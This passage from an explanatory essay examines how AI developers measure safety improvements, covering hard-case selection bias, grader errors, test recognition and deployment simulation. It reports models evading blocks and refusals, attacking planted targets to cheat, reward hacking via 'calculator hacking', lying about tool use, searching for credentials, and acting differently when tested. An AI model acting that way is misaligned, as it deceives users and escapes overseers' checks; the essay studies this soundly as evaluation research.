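Overlap between the test cases and the new model's training data is a separate problem from selection. In the worked example, the new model appeared much safer even though it had never trained on any of the test cases. Overlap can also mislead when nobody has selected the cases for failure. Suppose the old model fails half the time on 200 conversations, and 100 of them resemble the new model's training examples. The new model fails on 10% of those 100 and 50% of the others, so the failure rate across all 200 falls from 50% to 30%. A test that uses only the 100 similar conversations shows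 a fall from 50% to 10%, and rerunning the old model doesn't change that.

Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker kept out of training. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for this unfamiliar half, but readers can calculate the highest failure rate Astra could have had on it. Astra failed to refuse 2.7% of the high-risk biology attacks, so even if every failure came from the unfamiliar half, its failure rate there would be 5.4%. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives a maximum of 17%. Astra therefore refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar cyber attacks, so memorising one attacker's style can't account for most of its score.

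OpenAI also wrote some tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on them, although it may have trained on similar situations. In one test, a warning or an access restriction has just blocked the model during an office task. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier 64% of the time, and Astra did so 19% of the time. In another, a second AI model has just refused permission for an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of attempts, and Astra never did.

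A third test shows how a developer can limit training overlap and still choose cases that target an old model's weakness. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved. Afterwards, OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and planted a target in the surrounding infrastructure that a model could attack to cheat. It says it built no matching training exercises. Sol attacked the planted target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test around something its earlier models were known to do, and chose the tasks most likely to provoke it.

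OpenAI compared the same two models on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, which it had not chosen for being difficult. Astra's behaviour there raised about 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol's. The relative reductions in the three tests above were 70%, 100% and 100%. The tests measure different kinds of behaviour, so selection may not be the whole reason for the difference, but a reader who wants a single figure for how much better Astra behaves at work should prefer the 53%. (It describes OpenAI's employees, who may use the models differently from other people.)

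Training overlap affects tests of ability as well. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in a web browser component that were made public more recently. Astra's success rate on the new version was 31.5%, and GPT-6 Sol's results fell even further, from 81.7% to 5.5%. The two versions may not be equally hard or use quite the same scoring, so these drops don't measure the overlap exactly.

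### Tests from outside the company

Outside testers don't normally have a developer's collection of past failures, so they have to find their cases elsewhere. This removes one source of bias, but only some outside tests compare an old model with its successor. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), for example, compares models from rival companies. The models did well on standard safety tests and much worse against deliberate attacks, but this result is little help in judging whether any one company's models are improving.

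Transluce's study of simulated users in mental health crises covers several generations of models. It found a large drop in replies that reinforce delusions or mania, which supports the view that newer models are better in this area, whatever the exact size of the gains on OpenAI's own test.

Outside tests can also find failures that a developer's old cases miss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example from the autumn. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before release and tested them with requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests in earlier testing, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. A test made only of GPT-6 Astra's failures would probably have missed this, because it would have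 left out requests that GPT-6 Astra handled well.

After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw would not necessarily have reached users. The perfect score calls for the same caution as any other result on known failures, because OpenAI made the update after learning of the problem. A new set of requests would better test whether the fix works more widely.

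### How to make the comparison fairer

The easiest improvement is to rerun the old model on the same day as the new one, with the same settings and grader. OpenAI's recent system cards give fresh scores for older models. In the worked example, a rerun lowers the old model's measured failure rate from 100% to 43%, which removes the effect of bad luck but leaves the mix of cases unbalanced.

To correct the mix, the developer has to change the selection rule. The table shows what that would do in the same example, where the right answer is a tie.

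| Source of the cases | Type A | Type B | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model only | 50 | 10 | 43% | 17% |
| A third model that fails on 40% of type A and 20% of type B | 40 | 20 | 37% | 23% |
| A third model that fails on 30% of each | 30 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Old and new models together | 60 | 60 | 30% | 30% |

Using a third model to select the cases works well only if its weaknesses are no closer to the old model's than to the new one's. Another model from the same company may not meet this condition because it may share a base model with the old one, and Phang and colleagues found that the handicap carries over between models that share a base. They suggest using several different source models at once, but note that this costs more and doesn't remove the questions on which human annotators disagree.

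A test set that combines both models' failures treats the two alike, but the developer can't finish it until the new model exists. The developer also has to rebuild the set for each release and rerun every older model in the table. A simpler option is to keep two sets, one from each model's failures, and publish both results. If the new model does better even on the set chosen from its own failures, selection can't explain the improvement.

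Fresh cases help with both selection and training overlap if the developer collects them after training ends and without looking at which model fails. For jailbreaks, this means giving the same attackers the same number of attempts on each model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked, then carrying out new rounds of automated attacks. Rerunning old jailbreaks is useful for catching a flaw that has returned, but the new attacks are a better test of how robust Astra is.

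A developer could reply that this undervalues the repair of known failures. In the worked example, the new model gave 40 fewer bad replies in type A conversations. If those are about suicide and the type B ones are about mildly gory stories, the update was well worth making even though the total number of failures stayed the same. Selecting cases this way also doesn't make the scores false. OpenAI ran both versions of GPT-5 on its mental health cases in October 2025, so the fall in the failure rate from 73% to 8% can't be regression to the mean from an original 100%. The newer version handled those conversations far better. OpenAI estimated a smaller fall of 65% in production traffic, but that is still a large improvement for users in those conversations.

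## Checking the grader and other causes of a changed score

Choosing cases from an old model's failures can exaggerate an improvement even with a perfect grader. Graders also make mistakes, and developers change their graders, policies and safeguards between releases. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Any of these can change a score without a matching change for users.

### What 92% compliance can mean

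An automated grader produced the updated GPT-5's 92% compliance score on hard mental health conversations. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people who each approved 75% of replies at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

We can't read the 92% as the share of replies that clinicians would approve. Two clinicians who each approved 92% of the same replies would disagree on at most 16% of them, so they would agree on at least 84%. The clinicians' actual agreement was lower, so on average they must have rejected at least 11.5% of the replies they read. This doesn't contradict the grader's score, because the clinicians also rated replies from older models.

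Disagreement among the clinicians also limits how closely any grader can match them. An ideal grader would give the majority verdict on every reply. If a share m of clinicians holds the majority view, two of them agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², which is 74% when m is about 85%. At 71% to 77% agreement, even an ideal grader would therefore match a randomly chosen clinician only 82% to 87% of the time.

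The 92% is best understood as the share of replies that satisfied one fixed interpretation of OpenAI's guidelines. The figure is still useful for comparing models, because the same grader scored the August version at 27%. Suppose a clinician disagreed with the grader on 29% of each model's replies, and every disagreement shrank the gain. The clinician would approve 56% of the old model's replies and 63% of the new model's. The new model's failure rate would then be only 16% lower than the old one's, compared with 89% lower by the grader's count.

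### Why hard-case sets collect disputed cases

In Phang and colleagues' study, people disagreed more on the questions that survived filtering. On the two sentence tests, where five people had labelled each question, the disagreement grew with the strength of the model used for filtering. The researchers couldn't tell whether the surviving questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

A set of safety failures can come to contain many borderline cases in the same way. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are borderline, and the grader fails half of the replies to them. Of the other 9,900 replies, 50 are clearly unsafe. A set built from all the failures would contain 50 borderline conversations and 50 clear ones, although borderline conversations make up only 1% of ordinary use. An update that only taught the model to use wording the grader passes could eliminate up to half of the failures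 without fixing any of the clearly unsafe replies.

### Grader errors when failures are rare

A grader can be accurate on a hard-case set even if most of the replies it flags as failures in ordinary use are acceptable. The table shows results for a hypothetical grader that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable replies.

| | Random sample of 100,000 replies | Hard-case set of 1,000 replies |
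|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 200 |
| Real failures flagged | 9 | 180 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 100 | 1 |
| Share of flags that are real | 8% | over 99% |
| True failure rate | 0.01% | 20% |
| Measured failure rate | 0.109% | 18.1% |
| Measured fall if an update halves real failures | 4% | 50% |

In the random sample, only 9 of 109 flags are real, so the measured failure rate is about 11 times the true one. If an update prevents half of the real failures, the false alarms also hide nearly all of that improvement, because their number doesn't change.

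Developers can correct for known grader errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it catches) and specificity (the share of acceptable replies it passes):

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, this formula converts 109 flags per 100,000 replies into 10 failures. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. An assumed specificity of 99.91% would give 21 failures, and 99.89% would give a negative number. Measuring specificity to within 0.01 percentage points would take nearly 400,000 replies that people had confirmed as acceptable. Having people check the 109 flags takes far less work and removes the false alarms, though it doesn't find the failure that the grader missed.

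OpenAI's graders must wrongly flag far fewer replies than this one, at least in some categories. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns. Even if every one was a false alarm, the grader wrongly flagged only about 0.004% of replies. But two false alarms per 100,000 turns would make more than half of its flags wrong. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

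### Graders that treat models differently

If a grader makes the same mistakes on both models, comparing their scores can still show which model is safer. The comparison becomes unreliable if the new model writes in a style that the grader scores more leniently or more harshly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested AI graders on 6,442 replies checked by people, warns that a grader validated on one model's replies can be less accurate on another's.

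Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, measured how much the choice of grader can affect a measured safety gain. Four models each answered 300 clinical questions twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt telling them to check whether they had enough information. When the main grader, GPT-5.4-nano, scored the answers, the rate of unsafe, overconfident answers fell from 49.3% with the standard prompt to 24.7% with the cautious one, or about 25 points. When a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same answers, the rate fell by only 13 points.

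Three doctors also reviewed samples of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. By their judgment, the main grader caught every unsafe answer but wrongly flagged 45% of the safe ones. That error rate can't apply equally to both prompts, because the grader flagged only 24.7% of answers given with the cautious prompt, and the correction formula would then give a negative number of unsafe answers for that prompt. A developer therefore has to measure a grader's errors separately on each model's replies, using the kind of conversations in the test.

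The improvement was real. When Afrasyab kept the cautious prompt's section headings but told the models to commit to an answer, the unsafe rate rose to about 80%, so the grader wasn't just rewarding the headings. But the cautious prompt also reduced correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% on questions with enough information to answer. A safety score doesn't show that loss if it counts every refusal to commit as safe.

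Graders may also be more reliable in some categories than in others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI graders were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If graders are also worse at spotting unsafe advice to people in distress, mental health scores are less trustworthy than scores for violent content.

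In jailbreak tests, a grader's false alarms add up over repeated attempts just as real failures do. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success against a model that never gives harmful help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks based on many attempts benefit disproportionately from false alarms. OpenAI expects its jailbreak scores to vary more when attackers get more attempts, since both the model and the grader must avoid errors on every attempt.

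### Changed policies, graders and categories

If a developer changes its policy or grader between reports, the same replies can pass in one report and fail in the next. Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's hard-case rates for this reason.

A new grader can distort a comparison. Suppose the old grader fails 20% of the old model's replies and 16% of the new model's, while a more lenient new grader fails 14% and 11%. With either grader, the failure rate falls by about a fifth. But a reader who compares the old model's 20% in last year's report with the new model's 11% in this year's will calculate a fall of 45%.

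Changes to categories are just as easy to miss. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests into a single "hate" test to remove overlaps. These are the failure rates for three models before and after the merger. The March figures are the hard-case rates that Williams and colleagues used.

| Model | Hate, March | Harassment, March | Merged "hate", July |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 29.4% | 19.2% |
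| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 19.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 21.0% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 in both March categories but better in the merged one. Pooling the two old sets alone couldn't produce this reversal. OpenAI must also have changed the cases or the grading, or gotten noticeably different results when it reran the models.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the merged test was 1.8%. That is 68% lower than GPT-5.4's rate on the same test, but it would look like a 91% reduction if compared with GPT-5.4's old harassment score.

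OpenAI also renamed its "violence" category "gore" but says the underlying evaluation stayed the same. GPT-5.4's failure rate was 16.9% under both names, but GPT-5.1's rose from 14.5% to 20.0%. If the category has 65 conversations, as its scores suggest, the increase is only three or four failures. OpenAI says results vary somewhat between runs and advises against comparing scores from different tables.

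### Testing the model without its safeguards

OpenAI runs its hard-case tests on the model alone, but ChatGPT users get the model with other safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI describes classifiers that monitor the model and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it, as well as scans that block unsafe output in certain conversations. Users OpenAI believes may be under 18 get extra protection from gore and sexual content. Sol's 29% failure rate on hard gore cases therefore doesn't measure how often such replies reach users, especially teenagers.

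An improvement in the model may not carry over to the whole system. Suppose the old model produces 10 unsafe replies per 100,000 and the safeguards block 80% of them, so 2 reach users. The new model produces only 5, but they are subtler and the safeguards block only 40%, so 3 reach users. Testing the model alone is still a sensible way to find out whether training has made it safer, since a good filter could otherwise hide a bad model.

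Conversely, a new filter or a better system prompt can make users safer. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94% on suicide and self-harm with claude.ai's system prompt and 60% without it. Comparing an old model tested without such a prompt to a new model tested with one would attribute the prompt's effect to the new model.

One of OpenAI's tests for coding agents may involve a mismatch of this kind. The test measures how often a model avoids overwriting a user's data, and the score fell from 88% for GPT-5.5 to 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it had tested and deployed earlier models with extra cautionary prompts, which it dropped for GPT-5.6. It doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 scored 88% with those prompts. If so, Sol may be no more likely to overwrite a user's data than GPT-5.5 was without them.

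### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. This distorts a comparison if the new model recognises tests more often than the old one. Suppose both models fail 20% of the time when they don't recognise a test and 5% when they do. If the old model recognises 10% of test cases and the new one 50%, the measured failure rate falls from 18.5% to 12.5%, a 32% reduction, even though the two models are equally safe in ordinary use.

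#### How recognisable tests are

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% from real use and 5.1% from replayed conversations. The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

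OpenAI's Challenging Prompts were not among the six groups, which covered coding, mathematics, research questions, scheming and cheating. These prompts come from real conversations, so they probably contain fewer obvious clues that they are tests. But they are also unusually extreme, and a model might take an extreme request for a test. We therefore can't assume that the near-100% detection rate applies to them. That rate may be a better guide to how often models detect tests that developers write from scratch.

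A model may also be able to identify a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment evaluation in its written reasoning on the coding, mathematics and research tests, even though the detector identified nearly all of them. It mentioned one 26.8% of the time in the scheming tests, but almost all of these mentions came from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. Most of the other scheming tests had rates below 5%.

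Newer models may recognise tests more often. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The later version mentioned roughly twice as often that it was being tested. OpenAI found that, on a group of alignment tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned slightly more than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded or monitored, but found very little such reasoning in replayed conversations.

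#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Research from 2026 is mixed on whether models behave differently when they state that they are being tested, according to the review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that these statements had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved. Aranguri and Bloom found that they were associated with safer behaviour across several models and caused one of them, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more often.

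Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers study test recognition. One method is to suppress the internal signals associated with it and see whether the model becomes less safe. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that when this was done to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. The suppressed signals might also control safe behaviour directly, so this result may be weaker evidence than it looks that recognising tests had made the model behave more safely.

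In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They held 5,000 of its internal units at fixed values, which nearly eliminated statements about being tested and also made the model refuse less. But refusals fell even in responses that didn't mention a test, and the written statements explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. When the researchers preserved the part of the units' output that promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned. The units evidently affected refusal as well as statements about being tested, so the model no longer recognising tests can't fully explain the fall in refusals.

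Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model more cautious. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning about potentially harmful requests. The model refused more often when its reasoning mentioned a test than when it didn't. But according to the paper's abstract, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits.

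Telling a model about a test can have opposite effects on different models. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that when the instructions said safety researchers would review the response, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning, so searching the reasoning for such remarks would have missed the effect.

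These results don't justify subtracting a standard amount from a measured improvement to account for models recognizing tests. OpenAI could check this risk directly by running its detector on its hard-case set, the Challenging Prompts, and comparing how much the new model improves on the old one in conversations that look like tests and in those that don't.

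## Estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use

To estimate how often a model fails its users, a developer needs conversations that represent ordinary use. The developer can sample real conversations after release, replay recent conversations with the new model before release, or sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the imbalance. All three methods need an accurate grader, and each misses some kinds of failure.

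### Random sampling after release

The simplest procedure is to draw n of the new model's replies at random, grade them and count the failures, k. The estimated failure rate is k ÷ n. When failures are rare, the 95% confidence interval is roughly:

(k ± 1.96 × √k) ÷ n

The margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is 1.96 ÷ √k, where k is the number of failures the developer finds. It doesn't depend on how many replies the developer reads, so 100 failures give a margin of about 20% whether they came from 10,000 replies or 10 million.

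The table applies this to two of the categories that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT traffic. The failure counts are calculated from the published rates and approximate sample sizes. The intervals come from an exact method, which works better than the formula when counts are small.

| Category | Model | Failures found | Failures per 100,000 turns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
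| Hate | GPT-5.2 | about 36 | 17.8 | 13 to 25 |
| | GPT-5.4 | about 273 | 39.0 | 35 to 44 |
| Self-harm | GPT-5.2 | about 10 | 5.0 | 2.4 to 9.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | about 26 | 3.7 | 2.4 to 5.4 |

Hate failures clearly became more common. The measured rate of self-harm failures fell by about a quarter, but the two samples, with 900,000 conversations in total, were too small to rule out a rise in the true rate.

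If a sample of n replies contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 3 ÷ n, as explained earlier. For 700,000 replies, that is about 0.43 failures per 100,000. ChatGPT sends at least 3.2 billion replies a week by the earlier rough estimate, so finding no failures in 700,000 replies would be compatible with about 14,000 failing replies a week.

The interval reflects only random sampling error. Suppose 70% of replies go to users who share their data and 30% go to users who don't, and the failure rates are 10 and 20 per 100,000. The overall rate is then 13 per 100,000, but a sample drawn only from the first group would give an estimate near 10, however large it was. Results can also go out of date. Williams and colleagues took their GPT-5.4 sample from two weeks in March 2026, and people may use the model differently at other times of year.

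The main drawback of sampling real replies from a new model is that a developer can do it only after release, when users have already received the bad ones.

### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation gives an estimate before release by replaying a representative sample of past conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
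2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each category, and grade the replies. The share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

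The user messages are real, so the sample includes topics and odd requests that a test writer would never think of. A developer can widen coverage by replaying more conversations instead of writing more tests. The fifth step also makes it possible to check the forecast. A hard-case score can't be checked this way because it doesn't predict anything users will experience.

The method tests only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would have responded to the new model, or whether a small mistake would have grown into a serious one over the next ten turns. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but OpenAI still lists this as a possible improvement.

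Old conversations also can't show how people will use features added later. If a new model can control a user's computer and the old one couldn't, few of the replayed conversations will include requests for that.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, covering forbidden content, unhealthy replies to vulnerable users, and misaligned behaviour such as lying about tool use.

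The simulations correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of the 27 comparisons described earlier, and the hard-case scores did so in 16. The simulations' whole advantage came from the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were right 12 times. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulations were right 8 times and the hard-case scores 9 times, neither much better than guessing. This matters little in practice, since a developer rarely needs to know whether a rate will go from 5.5 to 5.0.

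Across all the tracked categories, including the misaligned behaviours, the simulations gave the right direction for 84% of the large changes.

Getting the rate right is harder. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between the forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A high correlation is fairly easy to get here because some failures are a hundred times more common than others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

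The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. These are three of the best and three of the worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
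| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Presenting facts it has reason to think untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method was most useful in the first row. Lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and OpenAI could have known this before release. A forecast that assumes no change cannot give that warning. In the last three rows, however, users encountered more failures even though the simulation had predicted fewer.

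#### Compared with assuming no change

The researchers preregistered a prediction that simulation would forecast failures better overall than the previous model's rates, but it didn't. They scored each forecast by how surprising the measured number of failures would be if the forecast were right. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66).

The average depends heavily on a few common failures. Compared with using the previous rate, simulation did worse on untrue facts by about as much as it did better on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference. Simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The previous rate is a good estimate when little has changed,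 but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

#### Compared with hard-case scores

The evidence that simulation forecasts rates better than hard-case scores is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers ran the comparison three times:

| Version of the forecasts | When they made it | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against hard-case scores |
|---|---|---|---|
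| First registration | Before GPT-5.4's release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Improved simulation | After release, before seeing the results | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected inputs | After seeing the results | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The final comparison with hard-case scores just passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and simulation did better in 6 of the 9 categories. But a test confirms a hypothesis only if the researchers settle the forecasts and the analysis before they see the outcome, and here they corrected two errors afterwards. These were the error in the hard-case forecasts mentioned earlier and a copying mistake that had put GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

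Both corrections made simulation look worse, so there is no sign that the researchers adjusted the data in its favour. Williams and colleagues say that readers shouldn't treat the final result as confirmatory. The only forecasts they completed before release didn't reach statistical significance.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. This first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was that model's most common misaligned behaviour in the study. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing the work the credit was meant for.

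When the researchers later searched a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment for unfamiliar misbehaviour, their automated audit found calculator hacking. OpenAI could therefore have discovered this behaviour before releasing the model. The old conversations contained no calculator hacking because GPT-5 didn't do it, but they did contain the requests that led GPT-5.1 to do it.

This single success involved a fairly common behaviour, so it doesn't show how well the audit would find rarer ones. For GPT-5.4, the researchers estimated that an audit of 700,000 real conversations would detect any new misbehaviour that occurs at least once in about 35,000 turns. A behaviour that frequent would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The calculation assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears 10 times or more. The audit found no new misbehaviour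 in GPT-5.4.

The method also made its worst forecast for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, the predicted rate would give 12 cases and the measured rate about 246. Anyone relying on the forecast would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly eliminated the problem, but the measured rate had tripled since GPT-5.2.

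To find the source of such errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay GPT-5.4's conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from chance or the simulated conditions. They then compared this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure how much the change in conversations mattered.

The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If those conditions had matched the real product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. This mismatch is easier to fix than a change in what users ask, but a later set of forecasts is needed to show that the fix worked.

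### Replaying conversations that use tools

Calculator hacking depends on a tool, and tools are hard to simulate. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, each depending on files, websites or earlier commands. Letting an untested model repeat those commands on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate what each tool would have returned. This simulator could see the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some network services. To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed another model, the judge, pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of these aids, the judge picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had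 all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used this approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 54,218 internal coding tasks mentioned earlier. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. By the method in the first table, the 95% intervals are about 24 to 48 for Astra and 57 to 92 for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys.

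The simulation was less convincing this time. The judging model picked the simulated transcript in 42.6% of pairs, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. To check whether Astra behaved well partly because it suspected a test, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so suspicions it wrote down don't explain the improvement, though unwritten ones could still have contributed.

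### A version for outsiders

Only developers have recent private conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish what they wrote.

Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced estimates of failure rates that differed from the rates in real ChatGPT traffic by an average factor of 2.44. Estimates from recent private data differed by a factor of 1.75. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often, which is better than chance but far from dependable.

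Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, and some misaligned behaviours are hard to recognise without it. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for those behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

Outside auditors can use WildChat to replay the same conversations with models from several companies, which no single company can easily do with private data. The resulting rates would be rough estimates, because people who accepted free access to a chatbot in 2023 may not resemble today's users, and the researchers checked the results only against ChatGPT. A sample of 100,000 is also too small for the rarest categories, since it would contain about four failures at GPT-5.4's self-harm rate.

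### Deployment simulation in a system card

In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard-case set, the pass rate for sexual content went from 94.4% to 94.8%, so a reader with only that score would have concluded that nothing had changed.

OpenAI judged that the rate was still low and that Sol met its safety standard. An extra 0.02% is small for any one user, but if Sol wrote all of ChatGPT's replies, the earlier figure of 3.2 billion replies a week would mean about 640,000 more violations each week.

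The two methods' results are more consistent on mental health, where both show an improvement, but the size of that improvement differs. In the tests with simulated users, Sol's failure rate was 95% lower than GPT-5.5's, while the forecast reduction in ordinary use was about 40%.

OpenAI made these forecasts by comparing a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, rather than with GPT-5.5's measured failure rate. This removes some of the error. For example, if the simulation makes both models fail twice as often as they would in the real product, the relative change will still be right. But a badly simulated tool could make the forecast wrong if it affects only one of the models.

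OpenAI also tested how realistic the simulation was by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the result with real traffic. The two typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

One of the two significant changes OpenAI reported could be a coincidence. OpenAI counted a change as significant if a difference that large would arise by chance no more than 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for testing many categories. If it tested 11 content categories and none had really changed, about one would probably look significant anyway.

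OpenAI did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5 because it changed its method and could no longer check its forecasts for that model. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old simulation and graders until it has compared their forecasts with real traffic.

### Weighted sampling

With random sampling and deployment simulation, most of the conversations a developer reviews are harmless. Weighted sampling lets the developer review more conversations where failures are likely. It is also called stratified sampling when the developer first sorts conversations into groups.

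Suppose an automatic filter sorts all conversations into two groups. The risky group makes up 0.1% of traffic, and the model fails on 5% of it. On the other 99.9%, it fails 0.002% of the time. The overall failure rate is each group's share of traffic multiplied by its failure rate, added together:

0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.00007

That is 7 failures per 100,000, of which 5 come from the risky group and 2 from everything else.

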